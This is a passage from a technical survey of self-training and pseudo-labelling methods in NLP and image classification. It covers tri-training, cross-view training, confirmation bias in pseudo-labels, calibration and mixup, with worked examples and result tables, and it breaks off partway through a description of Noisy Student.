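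Weiss, Alberti and colleagues (2015), in *Structured Training for Neural Network Transition-Based Parsing*, used the same two teachers and also retrained one of them, which makes their results more informative. Their own parser builds a tree one action at a time, using a network with two hidden layers to score the possible actions. BerkeleyParser and ZPar agreed on only 36% of sentences, but in those sentences 97.26% of words were attached to the right word. These sentences were easier than most, averaging 15 words instead of 24. Training on ten million words of text on which the two parsers agreed raised the network's test accuracy from 93.99% to 94.26%.

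Weiss and colleagues then trained ZPar on the same pseudo-labeled text, and its accuracy fell from 93.00% to 92.92%. ZPar scores each action by a weighted sum of hand-designed features, so it is strictly a linear model. This is a rare comparison of a linear model and a network trained on identical pseudo-labels, and only the network improved.

But the labels were less new to ZPar than to the network, because ZPar had helped to choose the agreed sentences and already produced those trees. When Weiss and colleagues trained on BerkeleyParser's output alone, the order reversed on the development data, with ZPar improving far more than it had with the agreed sentences and the network making only modest gains. They suspected that the agreed sentences lacked diversity for ZPar. The tagging experiments of 2003 fit that explanation, since both taggers gained far more from each other's labels than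 from their own. Weiss and colleagues did not report results for agreed sentences chosen without ZPar, which would have tested the explanation directly. Neither they nor Vinyals and colleagues trained a network on its own parses, so the success of these parsers is evidence about pseudo-labels from other models, not about self-training.

### Tri-training, step by step

Both groups took the idea of agreement from tri-training, which Zhou and Li (2005), in *Tri-training*, had proposed a decade earlier. The original method uses three models of the same kind:

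1. Draw three random samples from the labelled set, each as large as the set itself. Put each example back after drawing it, so that every sample repeats some examples and leaves out about 37% of them.
2. Train one model on each sample.
3. For each model, find the unlabelled examples on which the other two models agree.
4. Retrain that model on the full labelled set plus these examples, with the agreed labels.
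5. Discard the pseudo-labels and go back to step 3, until none of the models changes.
6. Classify new inputs by a majority vote of the three.

Agreement helps because two models that make independent errors seldom make the same one. Suppose two models each label 80% of reviews correctly as positive or negative. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of reviews and both wrong on 4%, so 94% of the labels they agree on are correct. If they share half their errors and the rest are independent, that figure falls to about 86%. If they share all their errors, agreement filters out nothing, and 80% of the labels are correct. With more classes, independent errors coincide even less often, because there are more possible wrong labels.

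The models therefore have to differ, and training them on random samples of the same data may not make them differ enough. Søgaard (2010), in *Simple semi-supervised training of part-of-speech taggers*, noted that tri-training with three identical models is just self-training. He used decision trees to correct the output of an existing tagger, with word clusters from an unsupervised program as extra evidence. The tagger alone was 97.15% accurate, compared with 97.26% after self-training and 97.27% after tri-training. In the largest round of tri-training, each tree received labels for the entire pool of 1.17 million words, so the other two trees must have agreed on every word.

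Søgaard proposed a variant, tri-training with disagreement, which adds an example to a model's training set only if the other two models agree on a label and the model itself predicts a different one, so each model learns only where it may be weak. The variant also reached 97.27%, but its largest round used an average of 173 words per model. Nearly all the labels in ordinary tri-training had matched what the trees already predicted.

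### Ruder and Plank's comparison

In 2018, Ruder and Plank tested self-training and tri-training on two kinds of network under domain shift. Their experiments are the best evidence from this period on how plain self-training affects neural networks in NLP.

The first task was to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews in four product categories: books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. The network learned from 2,000 labelled reviews in one category and 2,000 unlabelled ones in another, and Ruder and Plank tested it on the second category. The four categories give twelve such pairs, and they ran every method ten times. They represented each review as 5,000 numbers, one for each chosen word or two-word phrase, weighted to give rare terms more influence. The network had one hidden layer of 50 units.

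For self-training, Ruder and Plank first trained the network fully on the labelled data. After each further epoch, they added its most confident predictions to the training data. This selection method, called throttling, worked better than a fixed confidence threshold. The table gives accuracy for each test category.

| Method | Books | DVDs | Electronics | Kitchen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
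| Labelled reviews only | 73.47 | 75.91 | 75.61 | 79.58 | 76.14 |
| Self-training | 74.55 | 78.00 | 76.54 | 80.30 | 77.35 |
| Tri-training | 75.64 | 78.72 | 78.60 | 83.26 | 79.05 |
| Tri-training with disagreement | 74.44 | 76.99 | 78.30 | 80.59 | 77.58 |

Self-training helped in every category. Its average gain of 1.2 points removed about 5% of the errors, while tri-training removed 12%.

Ruder and Plank's other figures make it doubtful that agreement gave tri-training cleaner labels. In each epoch, tri-training added between 1,800 and 1,950 of the 2,000 unlabelled reviews, so any two of the models agreed on at least nine reviews in ten. If each model was right on about 79% of the reviews, the accuracy of the final vote, at most 1,580 of the agreed labels could be correct. Out of 1,900 agreed labels, at least 320, or about one in six, would be wrong. The final vote may explain part of tri-training's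 advantage, because three models voting together usually do better than one. Ruder and Plank did not report a vote of three models trained without pseudo-labels, so their results do not separate the effect of voting from the effect of pseudo-labels.

The second task was part-of-speech tagging. The labelled sentences came from the *Wall Street Journal*, and the text to be tagged was web text from question-and-answer sites, emails, newsgroups, reviews and weblogs. The tagger was a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word in both directions and carries information from one word to the next, and it started from pretrained word vectors. In the condition with few labels, it learned from 10% of the *Journal* data, about 3,000 sentences. Ruder and Plank ran each method five times and reported the spread between runs.

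| Method | Accuracy on web text | Accuracy on the *Journal* | Pseudo-labelled examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled sentences only | 89.14 ± 0.28 | 95.49 | none |
| Self-training | 89.09 ± 0.20 | 95.36 | 500 |
| Tri-training | 89.56 ± 0.16 | 95.94 | 20,500 |
| Tri-training with disagreement | 89.70 ± 0.08 | 95.99 | 7,700 |

With self-training, the tagger's average score on web text fell by 0.05 points, well within the spread between runs, and the changes in the five domains were just as small. So the tagger's errors don't seem to have compounded, but it did not learn anything useful either.

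Part of the reason may be that self-training added only about 500 examples on average, while tri-training added forty times as many (last column). Ruder and Plank reported only their best version of self-training, which selected 800 examples at a time, so adding more examples presumably did no better. Still, the table compares the two methods with very different amounts of added data.

Tri-training still helped when the tagger had all the *Journal* labels. It raised accuracy on the web development data from 90.34% to 90.70% without pretrained word vectors, and from 90.80% to 91.16% with them. The gain was 0.36 points in both cases, which suggests that pretraining had not already provided what the tagger learned from the pseudo-labels. Later work on tri-training with pretrained language models is a stronger test of this, because those models learn far more than word vectors do.

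Ruder and Plank also proposed multi-task tri-training, in which the three models share all their layers except the last. It trained five to six times faster than ordinary tri-training. To keep the output layers different, they penalised two of them for relying on the same features and trained the third only on pseudo-labelled examples from the new domain. This version scored slightly higher on reviews, at 79.15%, but with few labels it barely improved the tagger, which scored 89.21%. They also tested asymmetric tri-training, a method from computer vision that shares layers in the same way but uses only the third model for its final predictions. It scored 89.08% on the tagging task, no better than training on the labelled sentences alone.

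### Unknown words and familiar words in new roles

Between 7% and 11% of the words in the web text had not appeared in the labelled data, compared with 2.3% in the *Journal*. On these words, tri-training raised accuracy in three of the five web domains, for example from 57.48% to 59.11% on emails. It lowered accuracy slightly on newsgroups and by about a point on weblogs. Accuracy also rose on rare words. Ruder and Plank took this as a sign that tri-training suffers less from error propagation than competing methods. McClosky and colleagues had found a different pattern in parsing, where the gains were unrelated to unknown words.

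Tri-training reinforced errors on a smaller group of words, those that appeared in the tagger's training data but never with the part of speech they have in the new text. An example is a word that was always a noun in the *Journal* but is a verb in an email. These words made up at most 3.5% of the text. The tagger's accuracy on them was already only 11% to 25%, and tri-training lowered it in all five domains, by 0.3 to 1.1 points.

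Coherent errors should produce this result. All three models learned from the same newspaper that the word is a noun, so two of them will usually agree on "noun" and pass that label to the third. Drawing different random samples of the newspaper does not help, because none of the samples contains the word as a verb. Agreement therefore filters out only the errors that differ between models. However, Ruder and Plank did not report the variation between runs for these figures, and they left self-training out of this analysis. Self-training would have been the most useful comparison, since it has no other model to catch even some of its errors.

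FLORS, an older tagger with hand-designed features, was better on these words in most domains. It also had higher overall accuracy on the web test sets than every network, with 91.53% against 90.92% for the best tri-trained network. FLORS describes a word mainly by the contexts in which it occurs, so it depends less on how the newspaper used that word.

### Does the pattern fit the common view?

At first sight, the effect of self-training seems to depend on the model's complexity. Self-training improved the review classifier, which has one small hidden layer over word counts and is close to a linear model. It did not help the tagger, a more complex network that builds features from whole sentences.

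But the two experiments differed in much more than architecture. The tagging data had 48 classes, compared with two for the reviews. The tagger started at 89% accuracy and the review classifier at 76%, so the tagger had less room to improve. Only the tagger had pretrained word vectors. Self-training had also failed to help tagging with a linear model in 2003, when the C&C tagger gained nothing measurable from its own labels. Ruder and Plank's results could therefore have been predicted from the tasks alone.

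The usual argument that networks can memorise wrong labels doesn't distinguish them well from linear models here either. The review network had about 250,000 weights between its input and hidden layer. A linear model on the same input would have had only 5,000, still more than the 4,000 labelled and unlabelled reviews combined. With more weights than examples, a linear model can normally fit any set of labels exactly, including wrong ones. Ruder and Plank did not run a linear classifier on the same reviews, so their results can't show whether linearity mattered.

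### Stronger baselines and the wrong unlabelled data

The gain from unlabelled data also depends on how well researchers train the baseline, the model that doesn't use that data. Oliver and colleagues examined this for image classifiers. They reimplemented several methods on the same 28-layer network and used 1,000 trials to tune the settings of each method and of the baseline. Their pseudo-labelling method was essentially Lee's, with a confidence threshold of 0.95.

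On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, pseudo-labels lowered the error rate from 20.26% to 17.78% with 4,000 labelled images. On photographs of house numbers, with 1,000 labelled images, they lowered it from 12.83% to 7.62%. These relative reductions of 12% and 41% are evidence against a strong version of the common view, because the network was deep and the baseline was well tuned. But other ways of using the same unlabelled images worked better. The best combined an entropy penalty with a penalty for changing the prediction when the image changes slightly, and its error rates were 13.13% and 5.35%.

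Earlier papers had reported much larger improvements. One method had been reported to reduce the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 34.85% to 12.36% by using unlabelled images. When Oliver and colleagues tested the same method, the error rate fell only from 20.26% to 16.37%, largely because their baseline was much better. A different network with strong regularization reached 13.4% without unlabelled images. Much of the apparent benefit of unlabelled data can therefore come from comparison with a weak baseline, and the same caution applies to older comparisons in NLP.

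Pretraining worked even better. Oliver and colleagues trained their network first on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then on the 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, which gave an error rate of 12.09%. Removing every ImageNet class that resembled a CIFAR-10 class raised the error only to 12.91%. This supports the idea that self-training looks weak because pretraining is strong, although ImageNet's labels supplied information that the unlabelled images did not. Pretraining on ImageNet gave no convincing result for images of house numbers, which look very different from ImageNet photographs.

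In another experiment, the network had to distinguish six kinds of animal, but some or all of the unlabelled images showed other things, such as vehicles. Adding such images could make the network worse than using no unlabelled images at all. The network can only label a truck as one of the six animals, so the pseudo-label is always wrong. Oliver and colleagues did not retune the settings for this experiment, and better settings might have reduced the harm.

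More unlabelled data did not always help, even when its classes matched those of the labelled data. On house numbers, all the methods stopped improving at about 80,000 unlabelled images, and pseudo-labelling seemed to get slightly worse beyond that.

### Giving the student less to see

Agreement between models improves the labels. Clark and colleagues instead developed cross-view training, which makes the student's task harder so that it can learn even from predictions the network already makes. The main part of a recurrent network processes the whole sentence and acts as the teacher. Several small additional output layers act as students, and each receives only part of the sentence.

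For example, the network might have to find place names in the sentence "They traveled to Washington by plane". The teacher receives the whole sentence and labels "Washington" as a location. One student receives only "They traveled to" and must predict the label of the next word. To match the teacher, it has to learn that a place often follows "traveled to". Another student receives only "by plane" and must predict the label of the word before it.

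The loss on unlabelled sentences adds up the differences between the teacher and each of the k students:

L = (1/|U|) Σₓ Σⱼ D(p(y|x), pⱼ(y|x))

Here U is the unlabelled set, p(y|x) is the teacher's probability for each label, and pⱼ(y|x) is that of student j. D measures how far apart the two distributions are. During this step the teacher's predictions stay fixed as targets, so the students move towards the teacher. The students share the network's lower layers with the teacher, so what those layers learn also improves the teacher. Training alternates between batches of labelled and unlabelled sentences, and the finished system does not include the students.

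Clark and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks and averaged the scores over five runs. They compared it with word dropout, in which the student sees the sentence with random words removed, and with ELMo, a large recurrent network pretrained on raw text whose features feed into the task network. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Task | Labels only | Word dropout | Cross-view training | ELMo |
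|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed grammatical tags | 94.9 | 95.2 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| Short phrases | 95.1 | 95.8 | 96.6 | 96.5 |
| Names | 91.2 | 92.1 | 92.3 | 92.2 |
| Names, more classes | 87.5 | 88.1 | 88.7 | 88.5 |
| Parts of speech | 97.60 | 97.66 | 97.70 | 97.72 |
| Dependency parsing | 93.3 | 93.8 | 94.1 | 94.4 |
| English–Vietnamese translation | 28.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 29.3 |

Cross-view training improved every task and roughly matched ELMo, which was larger and needed many more passes over its text. With only a quarter of the labels, it did at least as well as the ordinary network did with all of them. Clark and colleagues left out the most obvious comparison, a student that sees the full sentence without noise, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from restricting the view. Some of it probably does, because in the tagging tasks, students that couldn't see the word they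 had to label contributed more than those that could. Removing the students that couldn't see the word lowered scores by 0.3 to 0.4 points on four of the five tasks, while removing the others lowered them by 0.1 to 0.2.

In one of their examples, the network corrected its own mistake. "Warner" occurred in the labelled data only as a surname, so the network at first labelled "Warner Bros" as a person. The unlabelled text contained "Warner" thousands of times, and after training on enough of it, the network labelled "Warner Bros" as an organisation, although no person had ever given it that label. Self-training can therefore correct a model's errors, contrary to the usual objection, at least when other contexts support a different label. A single example does not show how often this happens, and later work examined cases where networks instead became confident in their own wrong labels.

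Clark and colleagues also varied the network's size while keeping the task and text the same. Larger networks were hardly better than small ones when trained on labels alone, but accuracy rose more with size under cross-view training. If self-training harmed networks because they can fit too many patterns, the larger ones should have benefited less from cross-view training.

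## 2017 to 2020: how a network comes to trust its own wrong labels

The network that Clark and colleagues trained corrected its early mistake about "Warner Bros", but a network can also become more certain of a wrong label with every update. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers explained much of how this happens, mostly through experiments on images. Part of the explanation applies to any classifier trained with the usual loss, including a linear one.

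### How a pseudo-label strengthens itself

A classifier gives each class j a score sⱼ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ). If the hard pseudo-label is class k, the cross-entropy loss is −log pₖ, which equals −sₖ + log Σᵢ exp(sᵢ). The slope of this loss with respect to each score is

∂L/∂sⱼ = pⱼ − 1 if j = k, and pⱼ otherwise

Gradient descent moves each score against its slope. If the pseudo-label is class k and the model gives it probability pₖ, a step raises that class's score by the step size times 1 − pₖ and lowers every other class's score by the step size times that class's probability. The pseudo-label is normally the class the model already favours, so each step makes the model favour it more, whether or not it is the true class.

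Suppose a model wrongly gives a "not bad" review a 0.60 probability of being negative and uses "negative" as the pseudo-label. Its scores for "negative" and "positive" then differ by log(0.60/0.40), or 0.41. If training adjusts the scores directly with a step size of 1, the first step raises the "negative" score by 0.40 and lowers the "positive" score by 0.40. The gap grows to 1.21, and the probability of "negative" rises to 0.77. The next step moves each score by 0.23 and raises the probability to 0.84. After two more steps it is 0.90. Real training adjusts weights instead of scores, and other examples affect the same weights, but this example always pushes its own prediction toward "negative".

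The true label for the same review would push the scores more strongly in the opposite direction. When the model's confidence in its wrong label is 0.60, the pseudo-label pushes each score by 0.40, while the true label would push it by 0.60. At 0.90, the pushes are 0.10 and 0.90. A confident mistake is therefore easy to reverse if someone labels the example, but in self-training nobody does, so the correction has to come from other examples that share features with it, as it did for "Warner Bros".

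If a soft pseudo-label gives class j the probability qⱼ, the slope is pⱼ − qⱼ. When the model has just computed the label, q equals p, so the slope is zero. Soft labels create the feedback only if something sharpens them, such as a penalty on entropy.

In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) wrote out the gradient for logistic regression and for a deep network. In both, a wrong label enters only through the difference between the predicted probability and the label. Logistic regression multiplies that difference by the input, so an update on one review changes the scores only of reviews that share a word with it. A deep network multiplies it by a matrix of how each weight affects each score, which depends on the learned features and changes during training. An update can then affect reviews with no words in common, which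 may spread a correction or an error.

### Fitting individual wrong labels

The feedback does more damage if the model can memorize a wrong label that the surrounding evidence contradicts. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed how easily networks do this. The researchers gave every training image in CIFAR-10 a random label. A convolutional network with 1.6 million weights fitted all the training labels, and its accuracy on test images was 9.78%, about chance for ten classes. A network with a single hidden layer of 512 units fitted 99.34%. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. The researchers used the same training settings as for the true labels, and fitting the random ones took only somewhat longer.

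However, Zhang and colleagues pointed out that a linear model with at least as many features as examples can fit any labelling, as long as no example's features are a weighted sum of the others'. Text often comes close to this condition because most words are rare. Suppose each of 100 reviews contains one word that appears in none of the others. A linear model can fit any labels for these reviews by putting a large enough weight on each of those words. The weights on "excellent" and "dull" need not change, so the model can memorise the wrong labels without changing what it has learned from the rest.

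Linear models and networks differ when the pool of pseudo-labels is large. A linear model with 5,000 features cannot fit arbitrary labels on 100,000 reviews, so correct labels on similar reviews will outweigh many isolated errors, and the model may label the mislabeled reviews correctly in the next round. A big enough network can fit every error and repeat it. This is the best argument that networks are worse at self-training, but it applies only to isolated errors. If the teacher mislabels every review containing "not bad", a linear model can learn the mistake with one weight.

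It isn't clear that the ability to memorise harms accuracy on new inputs either. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that networks for handwritten digits needed more hidden units to reach their best accuracy when some of the training examples were noise. They suggested that a larger network can fit the noise without interfering with what it learns from the other examples. With random labels on CIFAR-10, they found no relationship between network size and accuracy.

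### Simple patterns usually come first

Arpit and colleagues also studied the order in which networks learn. They replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones. Accuracy on clean validation data peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell as it fitted the random ones. The network had learned general patterns before it began to memorise, so stopping training early can protect it from random errors in the labels.

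Liu and colleagues proved that a linear model can go through the same two phases. Their data form two tight clusters in a high-dimensional space, and each label has a chance Δ of being redrawn at random. The proof requires the ratio of features to examples to be between 1 − Δ/2 and 1. At first the model gives every example a probability near 0.5, so each label pulls on the model with a strength of about 0.5. With 80 right labels and 20 wrong ones, the right ones pull with a total of 40 and the wrong ones with 10. Once the model gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on every example, the right labels pull with a total of only 8 and the wrong ones with 18. From then on, training mainly fits the wrong labels, using directions in the data unrelated to the true classes, until the model has eventually memorised all the wrong labels.

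Recent measurements mostly confirm this order in networks. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), networks had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels after five passes through the data, and they predicted the true class for 83% to 96% of the corrupted examples. After 200 passes, they had memorised 96% to 98% of the wrong labels. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models trained on arithmetic and reasoning tasks also generalised first and memorised later, but their accuracy on new problems stayed near-perfect after they had memorised the wrong labels.

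Networks don't always follow this order, though. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports arithmetic experiments in which networks fitted the wrong labels before the right ones. Each update used the whole training set, and a wrong label could influence the update more than a right one from the start. A three-layer network trained on handwritten digits also fitted the wrong labels first.

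All of these experiments used inserted errors, mostly random ones, which differ from a teacher's errors. If the student starts as a copy of the teacher, it predicts the wrong labels from the start and never has an early phase in which it gets those examples right, so stopping training early helps little. The rule-generated labels for Hausa news that Zhu and colleagues tested were a similar case.

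### Overconfidence and the threshold

A confidence threshold works well only if the model is well calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested this with the expected calibration error. They sorted predictions into bins by confidence, took the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averaged the gaps in proportion to bin size:

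ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of predictions in bin m, and n is the total number of predictions. For example, if one bin holds 600 of 1,000 predictions, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80, and another holds the remaining 400, with an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.60, the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11%.

| Data | Network | Calibration error (%) | After temperature scaling (%) |
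|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85 | 2.02 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53 | 1.26 |
| News articles, 20 classes | Averaging network, 3 layers | 8.02 | 4.11 |
| Film reviews, 2 classes | Tree-shaped recurrent network | 6.63 | 1.84 |
| Reuters news, 8 classes | Averaging network, 3 layers | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The large image network was much more accurate than the small one but far too confident. Guo and colleagues found that calibration worsened as they made networks deeper or wider, although they did not claim that size was the cause. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the loss by becoming more certain. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. A first teacher trained on only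 100 labeled examples quickly reaches the point where it classifies nearly all of them correctly.

A linear model that fits all its training examples can become overconfident in the same way. Guo and colleagues did not test linear models, so the difference they show is between small and large networks. The text networks in the table are less overconfident than the largest image network.

Temperature scaling, their preferred remedy, divides all the scores by a single number T, chosen on labelled data that the network did not train on. With two classes, this leaves the ranking of examples by confidence unchanged. If T is 2, a threshold of 0.90 on the corrected probabilities accepts the same reviews as a threshold of 0.988 on the original ones. The correction helps to choose a sensible threshold, but it cannot identify which confident predictions are wrong, and with two classes it has no effect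 on throttling. It also needs spare labelled examples from the same source as the data to be labelled, and labels are scarce in self-training.

*CaliMatch* (2025) proves that better calibration lowers the chance of a wrong label passing the threshold. But a model can be well calibrated on average and still make all its errors in one group. In the example with 3,000 pseudo-labels, a teacher that gave every accepted label a probability of 0.95 would be perfectly calibrated on them but would still teach the student that "not bad" is negative.

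### Easy examples and favoured classes

Selecting by confidence also changes which examples the student learns from. Liu and colleagues note that methods that select trustworthy labels tend to choose easy examples, which contribute little to the gradient. In the formula above, an accepted label with a probability of 0.95 pushes each score by 0.05, while one at 0.60 would push it by 0.40. A strict threshold therefore keeps the examples the model learns least from. The model could learn more from doubtful examples, but their labels are also more likely to be wrong.

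Using the same confidence threshold for every class favours the common ones, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose 80% of reviews are positive, so the prior odds that a review is positive are 4 to 1. A threshold of 0.90 requires odds of 9 to 1. A review therefore passes as positive if its wording is at least 2.25 times as likely in positive reviews as in negative ones, but it passes as negative only if its wording is at least 36 times as likely in negative reviews. If the enlarged training set becomes 95% positive, the prior odds rise to 19 to 1, and the requirement for a negative label rises from 36 to 171. The calculation is the same for a linear model.

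Accuracy can also diverge between classes that start out equally common. In *Debiased Self-Training for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained a network with FixMatch on CIFAR-100, using four labelled images per class. FixMatch accepts predictions above a fixed confidence threshold and trains the network to repeat them on heavily altered copies of the images. Accuracy on some classes rose from 60% to 80%, while on others it fell from 15% to zero. Average accuracy improved, so reporting only the average, as is usual, would have hidden the losses. Which classes lost accuracy depended partly on which four images were labelled.

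Chen and colleagues responded by giving the network two output layers. One assigns the pseudo-labels but trains only on true labels, while the other trains on the pseudo-labels and is discarded after training. The pseudo-labels still affect the shared layers, but they no longer directly adjust the output layer that assigned them.

*The Rich Get Richer* (2021) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 20 labelled images for each of five classes and ten for each of the other five. One semi-supervised method lowered accuracy on two of the classes with ten images, and another lowered it on four. This did not always happen when there were more labels and the classes were better balanced. *DeCrisisMB* (2023) compared ways of correcting the same problem in text classifiers for tweets about hurricanes. Balancing the number of pseudo-labels per class in each training step worked best. A self-adjusting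 threshold helped the hard classes, but its pseudo-labels were less accurate than those of the uncorrected method.

### Arazo and colleagues: measuring the bias and reducing it

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, tested what is needed to stop the feedback. They trained a 13-layer convolutional network briefly on labelled images and then on all the images together. After each pass through the data, the network's predictions replaced the soft pseudo-labels for every unlabelled image, with no confidence threshold. One penalty discouraged the network from putting every image in the same class. Another, on entropy, pushed each prediction towards a single class, which soft labels alone do not do.

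They then added mixup, which trains the network on blends of two examples:

x = δx₁ + (1 − δ)x₂ and y = δy₁ + (1 − δ)y₂

Mixup blends two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and their labels, y₁ and y₂, using a random weight δ between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.7, the training image might be 70% cat and 30% dog, with a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". A hard label would keep pushing the predicted probability of "cat" towards 1, but the loss on the blended target is lowest at 0.7, so training lowers a prediction of 0.9. Mixup therefore limits the network's confidence, but it doesn't correct a wrong label.

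The other change was to include at least 16 images with true labels in every batch of 100. The table shows percentage error rates on validation images.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labels | 52.44 | 11.40 | 48.54 |
| With at least 16 true labels per batch | 35.08 | 10.90 | 46.60 |
| With mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 | 41.80 |
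| With both | 13.68 | 6.90 | 38.78 |

With 4,000 labels, mixup accounted for most of the improvement. With 500, neither mixup nor a minimum of 16 true labels per batch was enough alone, but together they cut the error from 52.44% to 13.68%. Batch composition explains much of this contrast. About 45,000 images were available for training, so a random batch of 100 contains about nine true labels when there are 4,000 in total, but only about one when there are 500. Requiring at least 16 less than doubles the number of true labels per batch in the first case and multiplies it by about fourteen in the second. Too many true labels also hurt, and with 64 per batch, the error at 500 labels rose to 19.40%.

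The same kind of network trained without pseudo-labels had test errors of 43.64%, 19.26% and 54.49% in the three settings, so plain pseudo-labels seem to have helped with 4,000 labels and harmed with 500. The comparison is rough because these are test errors rather than validation errors, and the baseline had extra data augmentation and dropout, which switches off random units during training. But the gap at 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels is large, and it shows that a deep network can gain a lot from its own labels even without special protection.

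Arazo and colleagues also tracked how certain the network was about the images it misclassified. This certainty rose sharply during training under plain pseudo-labelling, and mixup kept it lower. The result comes close to measuring confirmation bias directly, but it averages over the images misclassified at each point in training and does not follow individual labels.

Their results give little evidence that larger networks suffer more. With 500 labels and both changes, a network with 1.5 million weights had an error of 29.50%, compared with 13.90% for one with 11 million. The smaller network fitted wrong pseudo-labels and failed to learn its true labels properly. Light dropout cut its error to 14.14%, an early sign that noise during training can help a lot. The networks also differed in design, so size may not explain the difference.

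In a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points and four labels per class, a small network trained with plain pseudo-labelling settled on a straight boundary that a linear model could have drawn, and did not move away from it. Oliver and colleagues described the opposite failure on similar data, where the boundary bent around individual points.

### The first labels matter most

A weak first teacher makes more errors for the feedback to reinforce. Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) studied this in *Training from a Better Start Point*, using the same crescents and FlexMatch, a version of FixMatch with a separate threshold for each class. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 true labels per class, but much less accurate with two. After the first 25 of 200 training steps, the network corrected few of its remaining errors.

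Wen and colleagues then gave the network extra pseudo-labels from a clustering program for five passes through the data. The extra labels helped most at the very start, and less the later they came. This fits the arithmetic of the scores. Other examples can easily overturn a wrong label when the network's confidence in it is 0.60, but at 0.95 they have to close a score gap more than seven times as large.

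### Calibration under self-training since 2024

Newer methods make fewer errors, but their confidence is still unreliable. *Do not trust what you trust* (2024) found that several recent methods were poorly calibrated, and traced this to gradients that push the model towards high confidence on unlabelled images from the start of training, even when the predicted class is wrong. *CalibrateMix* (Rahman, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) found that on CIFAR-100, FixMatch and FlexMatch predictions with over 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time. Late in training, more than 13% of the unlabelled images still had wrong pseudo-labels.

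On CIFAR-100 with 25 labels per class, FixMatch had a calibration error of 21.19%, against 6.77% for a network trained on all the true labels. Rahman and colleagues did not report a network trained on the 25 labels per class alone, so some of this gap may come from the shortage of labels rather than the pseudo-labels. On the easier CIFAR-10, also with 25 labels per class, the errors were close, at 2.85% and 2.22%. FlexMatch, which sets a separate threshold for each class, classified more CIFAR-100 images correctly than FixMatch, but its calibration error was higher, at 29.54%.

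Rahman and colleagues also retested mixup. Their own version pairs each pseudo-labelled image with a truly labelled one, rather than blending two pseudo-labelled images, and matches easy images with hard ones. The table gives the error rate on CIFAR-100, then the calibration error, both in per cent.

| Labels per class | FixMatch | With random mixup | With guided mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44.45 / 35.88 | 50.53 / 38.05 | 44.05 / 35.43 |
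| 25 | 29.88 / 21.19 | 27.17 / 14.78 | 28.34 / 12.68 |
| 100 | 22.88 / 15.73 | 20.76 / 8.72 | 22.30 / 8.74 |

Random mixup helped with 25 or more labels per class but hurt with four, when many blends would have combined two wrong labels. Arazo and colleagues had also found that mixup needs enough true labels. Guided mixup avoided the harm but brought almost no benefit with four labels per class.

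Newer architectures are better calibrated than the ones Guo and colleagues measured, though still imperfectly, and their calibration still deteriorates when the data change, according to *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026). Self-training can also make calibration worse with little effect on accuracy. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), a language model went through five rounds of training on its own output. Its accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 56.7%, but its confidence, which had matched its accuracy at the start, ended 4.9 points too high. A confidence threshold chosen before the first round would let through more errors by the fifth.

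## 2019 to 2021: adding noise to the student

For decades, most attempts to improve self-training focused on choosing better pseudo-labels. From 2019, several groups got larger gains by making the student's task harder instead. The teacher labels each unaltered input, and the student learns to predict the same label from an altered copy or with parts of its own network switched off. Deep networks trained this way set a record in image recognition and gained several points in translation. These results are evidence against the view that self-training does little for deep networks.

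### Why noise gives the student something to learn

Suppose the teacher gives "an excellent, gripping story" a 0.95 probability of being positive. A student that starts as a copy of the teacher also gives 0.95, so it learns nothing from the soft pseudo-label. If noise deletes "excellent" from the student's input, the student may give only 0.60. Training then raises its score for "positive" by 0.35 times the step size, partly by giving more weight to "gripping". Cross-view training likewise hid part of the sentence from its students. Random noise has a similar effect without specially designed output layers.

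Noise can also spread a wrong label. If the teacher marks "not bad, kept me up all night" as negative and the noise removes "bad", the student has to predict "negative" from the remaining words. Other reviews containing "kept me up all night" may have correct labels, and training on them can correct the mistake. But if the phrase occurs mostly alongside "not bad", the student learns to treat it as negative.

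The noise can also act inside the network, through dropout or through stochastic depth, which skips whole layers at random. Networks normally use dropout in training but not when making predictions, so even ordinary self-training may add some noise to the student.

### Noisy Student

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, applied the idea at a very large scale:

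1. Train a teacher on the labelled images, with noise.
2. Turn the noise off and let the teacher label the unlabelled images.
3. Train a student at least as large as the teacher on both sets, using dropout, stochastic depth and altered images (rotated or recoloured, for example).
4. Make the student the new teacher and go back to step 2.

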